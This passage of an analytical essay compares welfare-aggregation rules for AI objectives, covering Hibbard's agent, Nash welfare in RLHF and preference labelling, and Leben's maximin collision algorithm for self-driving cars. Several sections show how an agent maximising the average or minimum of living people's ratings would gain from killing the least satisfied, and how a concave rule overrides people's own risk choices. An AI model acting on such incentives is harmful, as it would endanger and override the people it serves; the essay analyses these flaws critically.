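If the agent counts only the living, it gains from person 1's death even when nobody else benefits, because the average rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Anyone below the average is then at risk. Starting from ratings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, killing the least satisfied person raises the average from 0.50 to 0.65, and killing the next raises it to 0.80. The minimum rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 over the same two deaths, so both rules favour leaving only the most satisfied person alive. These figures assume that the deaths don't upset the others, who could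 otherwise remove the gain by giving such a future a very low rating.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They consider an AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people and had taken over society's main decisions. They write that if this AI maximised average utility and could control population size, it would prefer to keep the population small, by means that could range from birth control to "outright killing".

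They don't derive this remark, and their formula for the average has no term for population size, but an example can fill in the reasoning. If 12 units of consumption don't depend on human work, four people can have 3 each, and if one of them dies, the other three can have 4 each. In this case the agent gains from a death even if everyone is equally satisfied.

The same arithmetic applies to the minimum, although Growiec and Prettner don't say so. They expect an AI that cares only about the least well-off person to redistribute consumption until everyone has the same amount. If the AI counts only the living, it could then raise that amount by reducing the number of people.

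Person 1's death lowers the sum of utilities from 1.8 to 1.6, so an AI that maximises the sum gains nothing directly from the death. But if the sum includes people born later, the AI has a reason to create as many people as possible. Growiec and Prettner point out that this leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

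They also assume that utility drops to 0 at death, and they note that a living person's utility must then never fall below 0, since death would otherwise count as a gain. Hibbard's scale meets this requirement because no rating can be lower than 0. However, a person who rates life at 0 then counts the same to the agent as one who is dead.

### Counting whole lives

Economists who study changing populations normally still include the dead in their calculations. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) ranks complete histories of the world, from the remote past to the distant future, by how well each person's life goes as a whole, so killing someone shortens a life that the ranking still includes.

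If the three ratings of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 measured whole lives, and an early death lowered person 1's rating to 0.1, the average would fall from 0.60 to 0.57 and the minimum from 0.2 to 0.1. Neither rule would then reward the death in itself, although the average could still rise if the death brought larger gains to other people.

The average has a separate difficulty with births. A new person raises it whenever their lifetime utility is above the existing average, even if their life is not worth living. If 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and two people have utilities of −0.6 and −0.4, adding someone at −0.2 raises the average from −0.5 to −0.4. Blackorby and colleagues prefer a rule that adds up the amounts by which lifetime utilities exceed a fixed critical level $\alpha$:

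$$\sum_i (u_i - \alpha).$$

A new person improves the total only if their lifetime utility is above $\alpha$. The recommended $\alpha$ is above 0, so that huge numbers of people with lives barely worth living can't outweigh a smaller population with good lives.

This formula would be dangerous if a designer applied it to the current ratings of living people. With $\alpha = 0.5$, ratings of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 give a total of 0.3. If person 1 died and left the calculation, the total would rise to 0.6. The formula avoids rewarding such a death only if people stay in the calculation after they die.

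A minimum taken over whole lives can also guide decisions before anyone dies. Fleurbaey, Leroux and Ponthière (2010), in *Compensating the dead?*, ask how a society could compensate people who die young. Nobody can reliably identify these people in advance, and once they are dead it is too late to help them. The paper proposes encouraging everyone to consume more early in life, so that those who die young will have had more.

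To compare lives of different lengths, the three economists ask what steady level of consumption, over a life of some reference length, each person would find as good as their actual life. They then maximise the lowest of these levels. They derive this maximin rule from conditions that include respecting unanimous preferences and approving certain transfers from richer to poorer people.

In a small example, a hundred people live through one period, and half of them survive into a second. Society has 150 units of consumption to distribute. Each person's utility in a period is the square root of their consumption, and their lifetime utility is the sum across periods.

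| Consumption in the early and late periods | Lifetime utility of those who die early | Lifetime utility of survivors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 and 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The average rule spreads consumption evenly over the two periods. Maximin puts all consumption in the early period, because people who die young can consume only then. Survivors therefore get nothing in the later period.

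Fleurbaey and colleagues admit that such solutions are rather extreme. If being alive is pleasant even without consumption, survivors remain better off and the compensation is only partial. If life without consumption is worse than death, and society has enough resources, the best plan achieves full compensation by giving survivors just enough to make them indifferent between living on and dying.

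People can also undo the policy by saving. If everyone can save, and the planner can't tell who is patient or who expects to live long, the best the planner can do is give everyone the same amount, with no compensation for those who die young.

Their planner makes one plan before anybody has died, but an agent that keeps acting as people die would run into Hibbard's problem again. Once the person with the worst life dies, that person's lifetime utility is final, and nothing the agent does afterwards can raise the minimum above it. If the minimum is taken over the complete history of the world, a child who died in pain centuries ago may already have set it.

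### Keeping the dead from affecting decisions about the living

Most people would say that a past life, however bad, should not affect a choice between two policies for people alive now. Blackorby and colleagues turn this idea into a condition called independence of the utilities of the dead. If some people's lives are already over and are the same under both options, the ranking of the options must not depend on how well those lives went.

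Maximin violates this condition. Suppose one policy gives two living people lifetime utilities of 0.5 each, and a second gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If a third person has died after a life worth 0.9, the minimums are 0.5 and 0.3, so maximin picks the first policy. If the dead person's life was worth 0.1, both minimums are 0.1 and maximin is indifferent. Leximin satisfies the condition because it ignores a utility that is the same under both options, so it picks the first policy in both cases.

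Anyone who accepts this condition may also accept the principle that two histories are equally good if everyone has the same lifetime utility in both, whatever their birth dates and lengths of life. Together, the two ideas require ignoring the utilities of everyone a choice doesn't affect, living or dead. The principle allows us to rewrite both options so that the unaffected people lived and died long ago, without changing how good either option is. By the condition, their utilities then can't affect the ranking.

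Blackorby and colleagues then add strong Pareto, indifference to names, and continuity, which prevents tiny differences in utility from reversing a ranking. For a fixed population of at least three people, the only rules that satisfy all these conditions rank options by a sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(u_i),$$

where $g$ is continuous and increasing. The average and the concave rules both fit this form. A designer who wants absolute priority for the worst-off person can still use leximin, but has to give up continuity.

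## Hibbard's compromise between the average and the minimum

Instead of the minimum, Hibbard adopts the average of a function of people's ratings. If $r_d$ again stands for person $d$'s rating of a possible future, his equation 7.15 is

$$u_{q_m}(h', z', h_x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} f(r_d).$$

The function $f$ maps ratings between 0 and 1 to values between 0 and 1. It must be twice differentiable, with a positive first derivative and a negative second derivative, which makes the equation a concave rule. A small gain $\delta$ for someone at rating $r$ adds about $f'(r)\,\delta/n$ to the score of a population of $n$, so anyone's gain raises the score, not just the least satisfied person's.

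Hibbard compares $f$ to progressive taxation and means-tested welfare, which many societies already accept. He says the choice of $f$ determines how well the agent protects minorities from the majority, but he doesn't propose a formula for $f$. Because $f$ never exceeds 1, his limit on each person's influence still holds.

### How sharply should the function bend?

One function that meets the conditions is

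$$f(u) = \frac{1 - e^{-ku}}{1 - e^{-k}}, \qquad k > 0.$$

It runs from 0 at $u = 0$ to 1 at $u = 1$, and $k$ sets how sharply it bends. When $k$ is close to 0, $f(u)$ is almost equal to $u$ and the rule is almost the average. For any two policies, a large enough $k$ gives the same ranking as leximin. The slope is

$$f'(u) = \frac{k e^{-ku}}{1 - e^{-k}},$$

so a small gain at utility 0 is worth $e^k$ times as much as the same gain at utility 1. For $k = 4$, that is about 55 times.

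The three-policy example had utilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.60 under P, 0.25, 0.95 and 0.90 under Q, and 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 under R. The scores are:

| $k$ | P | Q | R | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.613 | 0.753 | 0.688 | Q |
| 4 | 0.8548 | 0.8769 | 0.8763 | Q |
| 8 | 0.965 | 0.955 | 0.967 | R |

Person 3 has 0.90 under both Q and R, so only the other two people affect the comparison. Q and R tie when

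$$e^{-0.25k} + e^{-0.95k} = e^{-0.30k} + e^{-0.60k},$$

which happens at $k \approx 4.05$. By $k = 8$, even P scores higher than Q.

An inconsolable person's constant rating cancels out when the agent compares actions, as it does under the average. In the group of 100, when the others lose more than 7,700 units for each unit person 1 gains, the agent diverts no resources at $k = 4$, because a gain at 0.10 counts only about 25 times as much as a loss at 0.90. It would divert resources only if $k$ were above 11.2.

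Deaths also cause fewer problems. If three people have ratings of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the score at $k = 4$ is 0.838. If person 1 dies and counts as 0, the score falls to 0.651, and improving the other two ratings to 0.95 raises it only to 0.664. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the death and, if it can't, to keep helping the survivors. Under the plain average, it would have accepted the death in return for the same gains.

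Tiny gains can still outweigh a death if enough people receive them. When everyone else is at 0.8 and $k = 4$, gains totaling about 3.4 outweigh person 1's death, compared with 0.2 under the average. The function also leaves the agent indifferent about the distant future, as the average does when the dead score 0.

### Power means and a single zero

Economists and AI researchers often use a different family of compromises, the power means:

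$$M_\rho(x) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 1$ this is the average, and as $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Arrow's formula for increasingly cautious people gives the same rankings, with $\rho = -a$. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) note in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that only this family satisfies a standard list of conditions. One of these is that the choice of unit makes no difference, so doubling everyone's utility leaves a power mean's ranking unchanged. Doubling can change the ranking given by the exponential $f$, but adding the same amount to everyone's utility does not.

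The formula breaks down at $\rho = 0$, but it has a limit there. For small $\rho$, $u^\rho$ is about $1 + \rho \ln u$, so

$$M_\rho \approx \left(1 + \frac{\rho}{n}\sum_i \ln u_i\right)^{1/\rho} \longrightarrow \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln u_i\right) = \left(\prod_i u_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

This is the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash, whose solution to bargaining problems maximises a product of gains. In the example, the geometric mean is 0.598 for Q and 0.545 for R. At $\rho = -1$, R scores slightly higher than Q, 0.491 to 0.487. The ranking switches at about $\rho = -0.92$.

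For every $\rho$ at or below 0, one utility of zero makes the whole mean zero. To prove this, let one person's utility be $\varepsilon$ and let everyone else's be anything above 0 and up to 1. The geometric mean can't exceed $\varepsilon^{1/n}$. If $\rho$ is negative, the average of the powers is at least $\varepsilon^\rho/n$, and raising both sides to the negative power $1/\rho$ reverses the inequality:

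$$M_\rho \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon^\rho}{n}\right)^{1/\rho} = n^{1/|\rho|}\,\varepsilon.$$

Both bounds go to 0 as $\varepsilon$ does, however well off the others are. So if the dead score 0, a power mean with $\rho \le 0$ fails the same way the minimum does, giving the agent no reason to help the survivors. When $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, a zero adds nothing to the sum, but the other utilities still raise the mean. With $\rho = 1/2$, utilities of 0, 0.8 and 0.8 give a mean of 0.36.

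Hibbard's conditions rule out this failure. His $f$ can't fall below 0, which excludes the logarithm and negative powers. He also requires $f$ to have a derivative everywhere on the scale, which excludes the square root because its slope is infinite at 0.

Other researchers have run into the same difficulty. Cousins says that maximising a power mean between the two extremes always rewards moving utility to the worse-off, "except around 0". *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) maximises a plain sum partly because a single person with welfare 0 makes both the geometric mean and the minimum 0. This is a serious drawback when the purpose is to keep any one person's data from having much effect on a result.

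A designer could give the dead a tiny positive score instead, but the ranking of outcomes would then depend heavily on how small that score is. The geometric mean ranks outcomes by the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities. If death scores one billionth, losing someone at 0.8 lowers that sum by 20.5, and doubling a survivor's utility raises it by 0.69, so 30 doublings outweigh the death. If death scores a billionth of a billionth, it takes 60 doublings to outweigh the same death.

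### The argument for priority, and the objections

Philosophers call the view behind these rules prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Derek Parfit developed the view in the 1990s, and Larry Temkin named it. Prioritarians care about how badly off people are rather than how far they are behind others, so they see no reason to make the better-off worse off when nobody gains.

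Hibbard's compromise gives the worst-off a lot of weight, but larger gains to others can still outweigh their interests. In Harsanyi's pneumonia case, under the exponential $f$ with $k = 4$, the antibiotic goes to the otherwise healthy patient, who gains 0.50, even though the cancer patient is worse off. It goes to the cancer patient only when $k$ is above about 6.3.

But prioritarianism doesn't specify a value for $k$, and the preferred option changes at different values in the three-policy example and the pneumonia case. The comparison with taxation helps only a little, because a legislature can revise tax rates every year, while the designer of Hibbard's agent has to write $f$ into its definition.

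Many small gains to people who are already well off can also outweigh one grave loss. Suppose one person falls from 0.5 to 0 and others rise from 0.9 to 1. Under the average, six such gains outweigh the loss, while with $k = 4$ it takes 96. In a population of 8 billion, $k$ would have to be about 25 to keep everybody else's gains from outweighing the loss. But that value is too close to the minimum for a small group. With $k = 25$ in the group of 100 with the inconsolable person, the agent would divert 56 per cent of the resources to that person and lower the others from 0.90 to 0.46.

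Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to limit such trades with an explicit condition. They want an AI to maximise people's power to reach whatever goals they might have, not their satisfaction. They measure the power $I_h$ of person $h$ in bits, so that someone who can reliably achieve any of eight goals has 3 bits, and combine these figures as

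$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

This ranks outcomes the same way as the exponential $f$ with $k = \xi \ln 2$. Nobody has less than 0 bits, because the present state of the world always satisfies at least one possible goal. A powerless person therefore adds 1 to the sum and doesn't cancel the others.

Under their condition, called Limited Trade-Off, some losses to one person can't be offset by any gain to another who started with equal power. With this formula, the limit for two people is a loss of $1/\xi$ bits, because even infinite power for the second person removes only one of two equal terms from the sum. But gains to a million other people could offset a loss of about $20/\xi$ bits. If $\xi = 1$, that loss would cut the number of goals the first person can reach by a factor of a million. So the condition limits trades between two people much more than trades between one person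 and a crowd. The proposal is still theoretical, although *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version, cautiously suggests that it might be safer than maximising utility directly.

Priority for the worst off doesn't help a person in permanent despair, whose rating is 0 in every future. A gain for that person would have the greatest possible weight, but no future contains one. Because the rating is constant, it cancels when the agent compares actions and doesn't affect which one it chooses.

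A concave rule can also override people's wishes about their own risks. Hibbard's agent applies $f$ in each possible future and then averages over the futures. Suppose an action affects only one person, who will end up at 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and the alternative is a certain 0.45. The gamble has the higher expected rating, 0.50, but with $k = 4$ it scores 0.77 and the certain outcome scores 0.85, so the agent refuses the gamble on that person's behalf. If the agent instead applied $f$ to the person's expected rating, it would choose the gamble. Kim and colleagues recommend averaging last, as Hibbard does, when the result of a single run matters most, and averaging first when a policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate.

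### Power means in the training of AI systems

Ordinary preference labels aren't enough to train a language model on Nash welfare. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposite preferences. In principle, we can distinguish these populations by asking people for slightly more than a single choice.

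Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, avoid that problem by scoring each answer directly. They train a language model with 3 billion parameters to maximise $\sqrt{UL}$, where $U$ is the user's welfare and $L$ is the model's "welfare", a score based on answer quality, length and the quality of the model's reasoning about the exchange. If either value is zero, the whole score is zero. The researchers welcome this because it means that training can't ignore either side. This is reasonable here, since a zero affects the score of only one answer. The method raised combined welfare over the baselines by 7.2 per cent on the kinds of task used in training and by 10.5 per cent on others.

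Groups of people are harder to balance than a single user and a model. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, train models for several national or demographic groups, each of which keeps its preference data private and sends back only scores. They start from a formula by Park and colleagues,

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the score from group $i$ and $N$ is the number of groups. With a negative $\alpha$, this ranks answers as the exponential $f$ does with $k = -\alpha$. But they replace $\alpha$ with a separate positive weight for each group. Positive values bend the formula the other way, so all the priority for badly served groups has to come from the weights. A group whose running score is 0.1 below another's gets about 2.7 times its weight.

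In tests on models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, the method improved the worst group's score by up to 28 per cent over the average rule and usually kept a higher overall score than the minimum rule. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also found that an adaptive version of $\alpha$ gave the best balance between fairness and performance. But the weights depend on how low a group's score is, not on whether training can raise it. If one group were stuck at 0.2 while another had reached 0.8, the first group would have about 400 times the second's weight, which is close to the minimum rule's problem with the inconsolable person.

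Small changes in the exponent $\rho$ can lead to very different policies, so Kim and colleagues compute a short list of policies and let people choose, rather than trying to find the right exponent. For every exponent from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy on the list must achieve a set share of the best possible score. In a health programme with too few staff to contact everyone, three policies were enough for a share of 60 per cent. The guarantee requires every reward to be above zero. The maximum length of the list grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, so it has no limit if the smallest can be arbitrarily close to 0.

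### Whose preferences should people label?

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) applied a concave rule to the collection of training data. An AI system can cheaply guess which of two answers a person would prefer, but it guesses better for some people than for others. A developer with a limited budget for human labels has to decide which people's guessed preferences to replace with labels from the people themselves.

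The researchers define person $i$'s utility $U_i$ as 1 minus the average squared error in the labels that represent that person. A human label has no error. They then choose which labels to buy so as to maximise

$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}, \qquad \rho \le 1,$$

with a logarithm in place of the power when $\rho = 0$. The weights $w_i$ let a developer favour a chosen group. The shift $\varepsilon$, set to 0.5, keeps every term finite even when someone's utility is 0. With equal weights and $\rho$ below 1, this is equation 7.15 with a particular $f$, apart from a change of scale. At $\rho = -5$, a gain at utility 0 counts $3^6 = 729$ times as much as one at utility 1.

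The method, called WAPA, estimates the error in each guess by comparing it with the guesses of three other models. It then repeatedly buys the label that adds most to the estimated $J$. Ding and colleagues prove that choosing labels one at a time in this way maximizes the estimate. For each person, WAPA buys the label with the largest estimated error first, so later labels bring smaller improvements, and the concave function never gives later improvements more weight. WAPA therefore never has to buy a less useful label to reach a more useful one.

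Another theorem concerns groups that each need a minimum level of accuracy. Maximising the average can miss a group's target even when the budget is large enough to meet every target, while suitable weights always allow a choice that meets them all. In the proof's example, two people start with utilities of $\delta$ and $\delta/2$, and the developer can buy one label, which would raise either person's utility to 1. To maximise the average, the developer buys it for the second person, who gains more, but it is the first person who has a target of 1. This supports giving the first person a larger weight, but it doesn't support a concave rule, because maximising the average already helps the worse-off person.

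If a single allocation has the highest minimum, a sufficiently negative $\rho$ always selects it, whatever the weights, but $\rho$ may have to be very negative. With 77 people, equal weights, a best minimum of 0.80 and a second-best of 0.79, the theorem's condition requires $\rho$ to be below about $-560$.

The main experiments used four collections of 67 to 77 invented people each and obtained labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons, using model-generated preferences instead of human labels. In the African collection, the average utility of the worst-off tenth was 77.1 per cent with AI guesses alone, 81.8 per cent with randomly chosen labels and 87.5 per cent with WAPA, even at $\rho = 1$. Lowering $\rho$ to $-5$ raised that average by only 0.08 to 0.29 points across the four collections.

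The starting utilities help explain this small effect. The average person in the African collection began at about 0.82 and the worst-off tenth at 0.77. Even at $\rho = -5$, a gain for someone at 0.77 counts only about 1.25 times as much as the same gain at 0.82. Changing the weights had a far larger effect. Doubling them for a randomly chosen tenth of the people raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 points and left others worse off. Lowering $\rho$ then restored 1.2 to 1.5 points to the worst-off tenth.

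Ding and colleagues also trained language models on the resulting labels. With a fifth of the labels bought, WAPA closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in average utility between training on AI guesses alone and training on only the correct labels. They compared four settings of $\rho$ and the weights in two collections. Across those settings, each measure of the trained model's accuracy for people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points, while WAPA's lead over random selection was at least 0.37 points. So WAPA's estimates of where the AI guesses were wrong improved the trained models much more than any particular degree of priority for the people the AI represented badly.

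## Leben's collision algorithm for self-driving cars

When a self-driving car can't avoid a crash, its choice of manoeuvre affects each nearby person's chance of survival. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben proposed that the car treat these chances as utilities and apply maximin to them. He offered this as an alternative to the utilitarian solution, which adds up the chances and therefore ranks manoeuvres as the average rule does.

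Engineers told Leben that such dilemmas are too rare to matter. In his later book, Leben replies that American drivers covered about 3 trillion miles in 2014 and had around 30,000 fatal crashes, so cars ten times as safe would still have about 3,000 a year. A car also compares possible collisions in ordinary driving, whenever it steers a little further from one hazard and closer to another, and these small choices add up over billions of journeys.

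### From speeds and angles to chances of survival

The car first classifies what is around it as objects, pedestrians, cyclists or vehicles. For each path that leads to a collision, it estimates the risk of death for every person affected, so a vehicle with three occupants gets three estimates. Each estimate depends on how fast the car and the other party approach each other, the angle between them, and the person's protection, age and body size. The car can use averages for age and body size if it can't observe them. Leben expects the data for these estimates to come from records of past crashes, which is one reason he measures harm by the risk of death.

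The car applies its moral rule when it scores a whole path. In one of Leben's examples, a path that hits a cyclist carries a risk of 10 for the car's passenger and 80 for the cyclist. A utilitarian car scores this path at 90, and a car that protects only its passenger scores it at 10. Leben's car scores it at 80, the risk to the worst-off person, and looks for the path where that figure is lowest.

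Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post about Leben's paper, works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrians. If it swerves, it hits a wall. The chances of survival are:

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Lowest | Average | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
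| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.238 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.794 | 3.97 |

The lowest chance of survival is higher if the car brakes, so it brakes. If the chance of surviving a collision were instead 0.01 for the pedestrians and 0.05 for the passenger, the car would swerve. It would swerve in both cases under the average rule.

The book also describes a way to build the rule into a car's steering. Some robots navigate by an imaginary landscape in which the destination is a hollow, obstacles are hills, and the robot moves downhill. Leben makes each hill as high as the risk to the worst-off person in that collision. He accepts that a strong enough pull from the destination could then outweigh the effect of a hill. Another drawback, which he doesn't mention, is that a collision that endangers ten people produces a hill of the same height as one that endangers a single person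 equally badly, because the height depends on only one person's risk.

### Two ways to break a tie

The full procedure now distinguishes between those collisions, but Leben's original version did not. In that version, when two manoeuvres have the same lowest chance, the car crosses out every copy of that value and compares what remains. If the manoeuvres are still tied, it chooses at random. The book calls this rule Maximin+ and replaces it with leximin, which crosses out one copy at a time.

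The change from Maximin+ to Leximin matters when a vehicle will certainly kill five people unless it swerves and kills one. Maximin+ removes all the deaths from both options, which leaves only survivors, so it chooses at random. Leximin removes one death from each option. Four deaths then remain if the vehicle goes straight and none if it swerves, so the vehicle swerves.

Leben gave up Maximin+ because it can miss an improvement that makes nobody worse off. If three people get payoffs of 1, 2 and 2 under one option and 1, 1 and 2 under another, the first is better for the second person and worse for no one. Maximin+ removes every 1, which leaves only 2s in both options, so it ranks them equally. Leximin ranks the first option higher, as the strong Pareto condition requires.

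But exact ties will be rare when a computer estimates probabilities to several decimal places. If hitting one pedestrian would leave her a 4.99 per cent chance of survival, and hitting five others would leave each of them a 5 per cent chance, a car following leximin will hit the five.

### Twenty people and two manoeuvres

An invented example shows how much the rule can give up for the person with the lowest chance. Twenty people are in danger, and the car has two manoeuvres:

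| Manoeuvre | One person | Each of the other 19 | Lowest | Average | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.941 | 18.82 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.40 |

The average rule picks manoeuvre 1 and maximin picks manoeuvre 2. Leben's full procedure also picks manoeuvre 2, in both its original and revised versions, because the lowest survival chances differ and there is no tie to break. Compared with manoeuvre 1, manoeuvre 2 raises one person's chance of survival by one percentage point and lowers that of the other nineteen by 97 points each. If the deaths are independent, manoeuvre 2 has a 67 per cent chance of leaving no survivors.

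If manoeuvre 2 gave everyone exactly a 1 per cent chance, the lowest chances would tie and leximin would switch to manoeuvre 1. Raising everyone's chance under manoeuvre 2 to 1.01 per cent would switch it back, cutting the expected number of survivors from about 19 to 0.2.

Leben predicts that a utilitarian algorithm would have fewer collisions overall, while his own might have fewer fatal ones. If both algorithms face the same choices with the same accurate estimates, his can't have fewer expected deaths, because the utilitarian algorithm picks the highest average chance of survival, which by definition minimises expected deaths. His could still have fewer fatal crashes, since a crash that kills five people counts once. He suggests testing the rules in simulations with millions of interactions.

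### Would people behind the veil agree to it?

Leben defends the rule on the assumption, taken from Rawls, that self-interested people behind the veil of ignorance would choose it. Rawls applied the principle only to society's basic institutions, so Leben needs a separate argument for using it in individual crashes.

Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects the proposal. His argument uses the Archimedean property, a standard condition on rational preferences. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the condition requires that some gamble with a high enough chance of A and a small enough chance of C is still better than B. Applied to the twenty people, the reasoning is:

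1. The right rule for a crash is the one that self-interested people would choose behind the veil.
2. Their preferences have the Archimedean property.
3. They prefer a 99 per cent chance of survival to 2 per cent, and 2 per cent to 1 per cent.
4. They therefore prefer manoeuvre 1 to manoeuvre 2 if the chance of being the one person at 1 per cent is small enough, as it will be in a large enough group.
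5. Maximin picks manoeuvre 2 however large the group is, so they would not choose maximin.

Someone equally likely to be any of the twenty people has a 94.1 per cent chance of surviving manoeuvre 1 and a 2 per cent chance of surviving manoeuvre 2. Even with only two people, one with a 1 per cent chance of surviving manoeuvre 1 and the other with a 99 per cent chance, someone equally likely to be either has a 50 per cent chance of surviving it.

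Extreme caution can justify maximin in Arrow's formula, where a very cautious person gives up high utilities to avoid low ones, but it can't in a crash. If we ignore injuries, each person in a crash either lives or dies, so however much someone dislikes risk, the better manoeuvre for them is the one that makes their survival more likely. Keeling credits the philosopher Richard Pettigrew with the related point that survival is plausibly one of Rawls's primary goods, but a chance of survival is much less obviously one.

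A defender could object to step 4 by denying, as Rawls did, that people behind the veil can assign any probability to being a particular person. This objection would be awkward for Leben, who argues that people would care about the second-lowest payoff because they have an equal chance of being the person who receives it. If they can use equal chances to break ties, it is hard to see why they should ignore them otherwise, and using them throughout leads to Harsanyi's average.

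Leben anticipates the comparison with Harsanyi in a note, saying that his rule doesn't calculate the probability of being each person because that would let the happiness of many outweigh one person's suffering. He also cites the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's idea that people can fairly complain if a rule discounts their lives by lumping them in with others. This is a better defence than the appeal to self-interest, but it doesn't clearly favour maximin in the example, since the one person can complain about losing a percentage point under manoeuvre 1, while each of the other nineteen can complain about losing 97 points under manoeuvre 2.

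Philosophical Disquisitions reports another of Leben's replies, that any moral rule gives counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. This is no reason to prefer maximin to the average, even if it is true. Leben's later switch to leximin doesn't answer Keeling either, since Keeling's example contains no tie.

Other writers also start from Rawls but don't rely on maximin alone. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (2020) describes a system that drives normally until it detects a dilemma, then estimates the harm to each type of road user and applies a Rawlsian, a utilitarian or an egalitarian policy. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, draw on a different part of Rawls's work. They argue that any proposed solution to such dilemmas must deal with the fact that citizens of liberal democracies hold reasonable moral views that can't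 all be reconciled. On that approach, showing that maximin follows from one moral theory isn't enough.

### Helmets and remaining years of life

In 2016 Jesse Kirkpatrick, a motorcyclist writing in *Slate*, objected that crash algorithms would penalise riders for wearing helmets, because a car would be programmed to hit whoever was more likely to survive. Leben answers that nobody would give up a helmet for this reason, since ordinary crashes are far more common than dilemmas. He adds that the algorithm isn't designed to target anyone. The first answer is convincing, but the second won't comfort riders, who face the extra risk even if the algorithm isn't designed to target them.

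The average rule would also hit a helmeted rider rather than a bareheaded one, but maximin would do so even when it means hitting more people. Suppose a collision leaves a helmeted rider with a 60 per cent chance of survival and a bareheaded rider with 40 per cent, and anyone the car misses is safe. If the car must hit either one bareheaded rider or two with helmets, the average rule would hit the bareheaded rider, while maximin would hit the two with helmets and would still do so if there were ten.

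Another objection is that survival chances don't reflect how much life each person has left. Leben responds that the car could multiply each chance by the person's remaining quality-adjusted life years, a measure health services use to compare treatments. He thinks self-interested people behind the veil would favour someone with more of these years ahead, although he worries about public outrage.

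Under maximin, however, the adjustment can do the opposite. Take a young person with 30 such years left and an old person with 5. The car can give either one a 90 per cent chance of survival, which leaves the other with 10 per cent. Without the adjustment, the two choices tie and the car picks at random. With it, protecting the young person gives values of 27 for the young person and 0.5 for the old one, and protecting the old person gives 3 and 4.5. The lowest value is higher in the second case, so the car always protects the old person. The average rule would protect the young one.

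### What changes when the utility is a chance of survival

Everyone is still alive when the car chooses a manoeuvre, so the designer doesn't have to decide how to score a dead person, which was the difficulty in Hibbard's design. Two manoeuvres also seldom get the same score, because almost any manoeuvre changes the lowest chance of survival a little.

Under Leben's algorithm, the survival chance of a person who is almost certain to die can still determine what the car does. If someone already badly injured has a 0.1 per cent chance of survival when the car brakes and a 0.2 per cent chance when it swerves, the car swerves, even if this lowers everyone else's chance from 99 to 3 per cent. The same problem arises with an inconsolable person whose rating changes very slightly.

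The result also depends on taking the minimum over people's chances of survival instead of over actual outcomes. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected minimum that Hibbard's agent would maximise is the chance that everyone survives. With independent deaths, this is about 0.8 per cent for manoeuvre 1 and practically zero for manoeuvre 2, so the agent would choose manoeuvre 1, as the average rule does. If the twenty people lived or died together under manoeuvre 2, the chance that all of them survived would be 2 per cent, and the agent would choose manoeuvre 2. Leben's algorithm makes the same choice in both situations because it uses only each person's own chance.

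The car's estimates would have to be extremely accurate, because small differences in the lowest chance of survival decide what it does. In the case with four pedestrians, the car brakes because each pedestrian then has a 5 per cent chance of survival, while the passenger would have only 1 per cent if the car swerved into the wall. If it wrongly estimates one pedestrian's chance at 0.9 per cent, it swerves. As with Hibbard's agent, independent errors would lower the estimated minimum more in a larger group, so these errors would tend to make the car spare larger groups.

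## MaxMin-RLHF and language models trained for the worst-served group

Leben's car can compare people's positions because everyone's chance of survival runs from 0 to 1. People's choices between a language model's answers don't provide a shared scale like this, but researchers have still applied the minimum rule to them, most directly in MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains one model for whichever group of users currently gets the lowest reward.

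### How one reward model averages over groups

RLHF usually fits its reward model with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, the chance that someone prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 1 in reward means a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 2 means 88 per cent.

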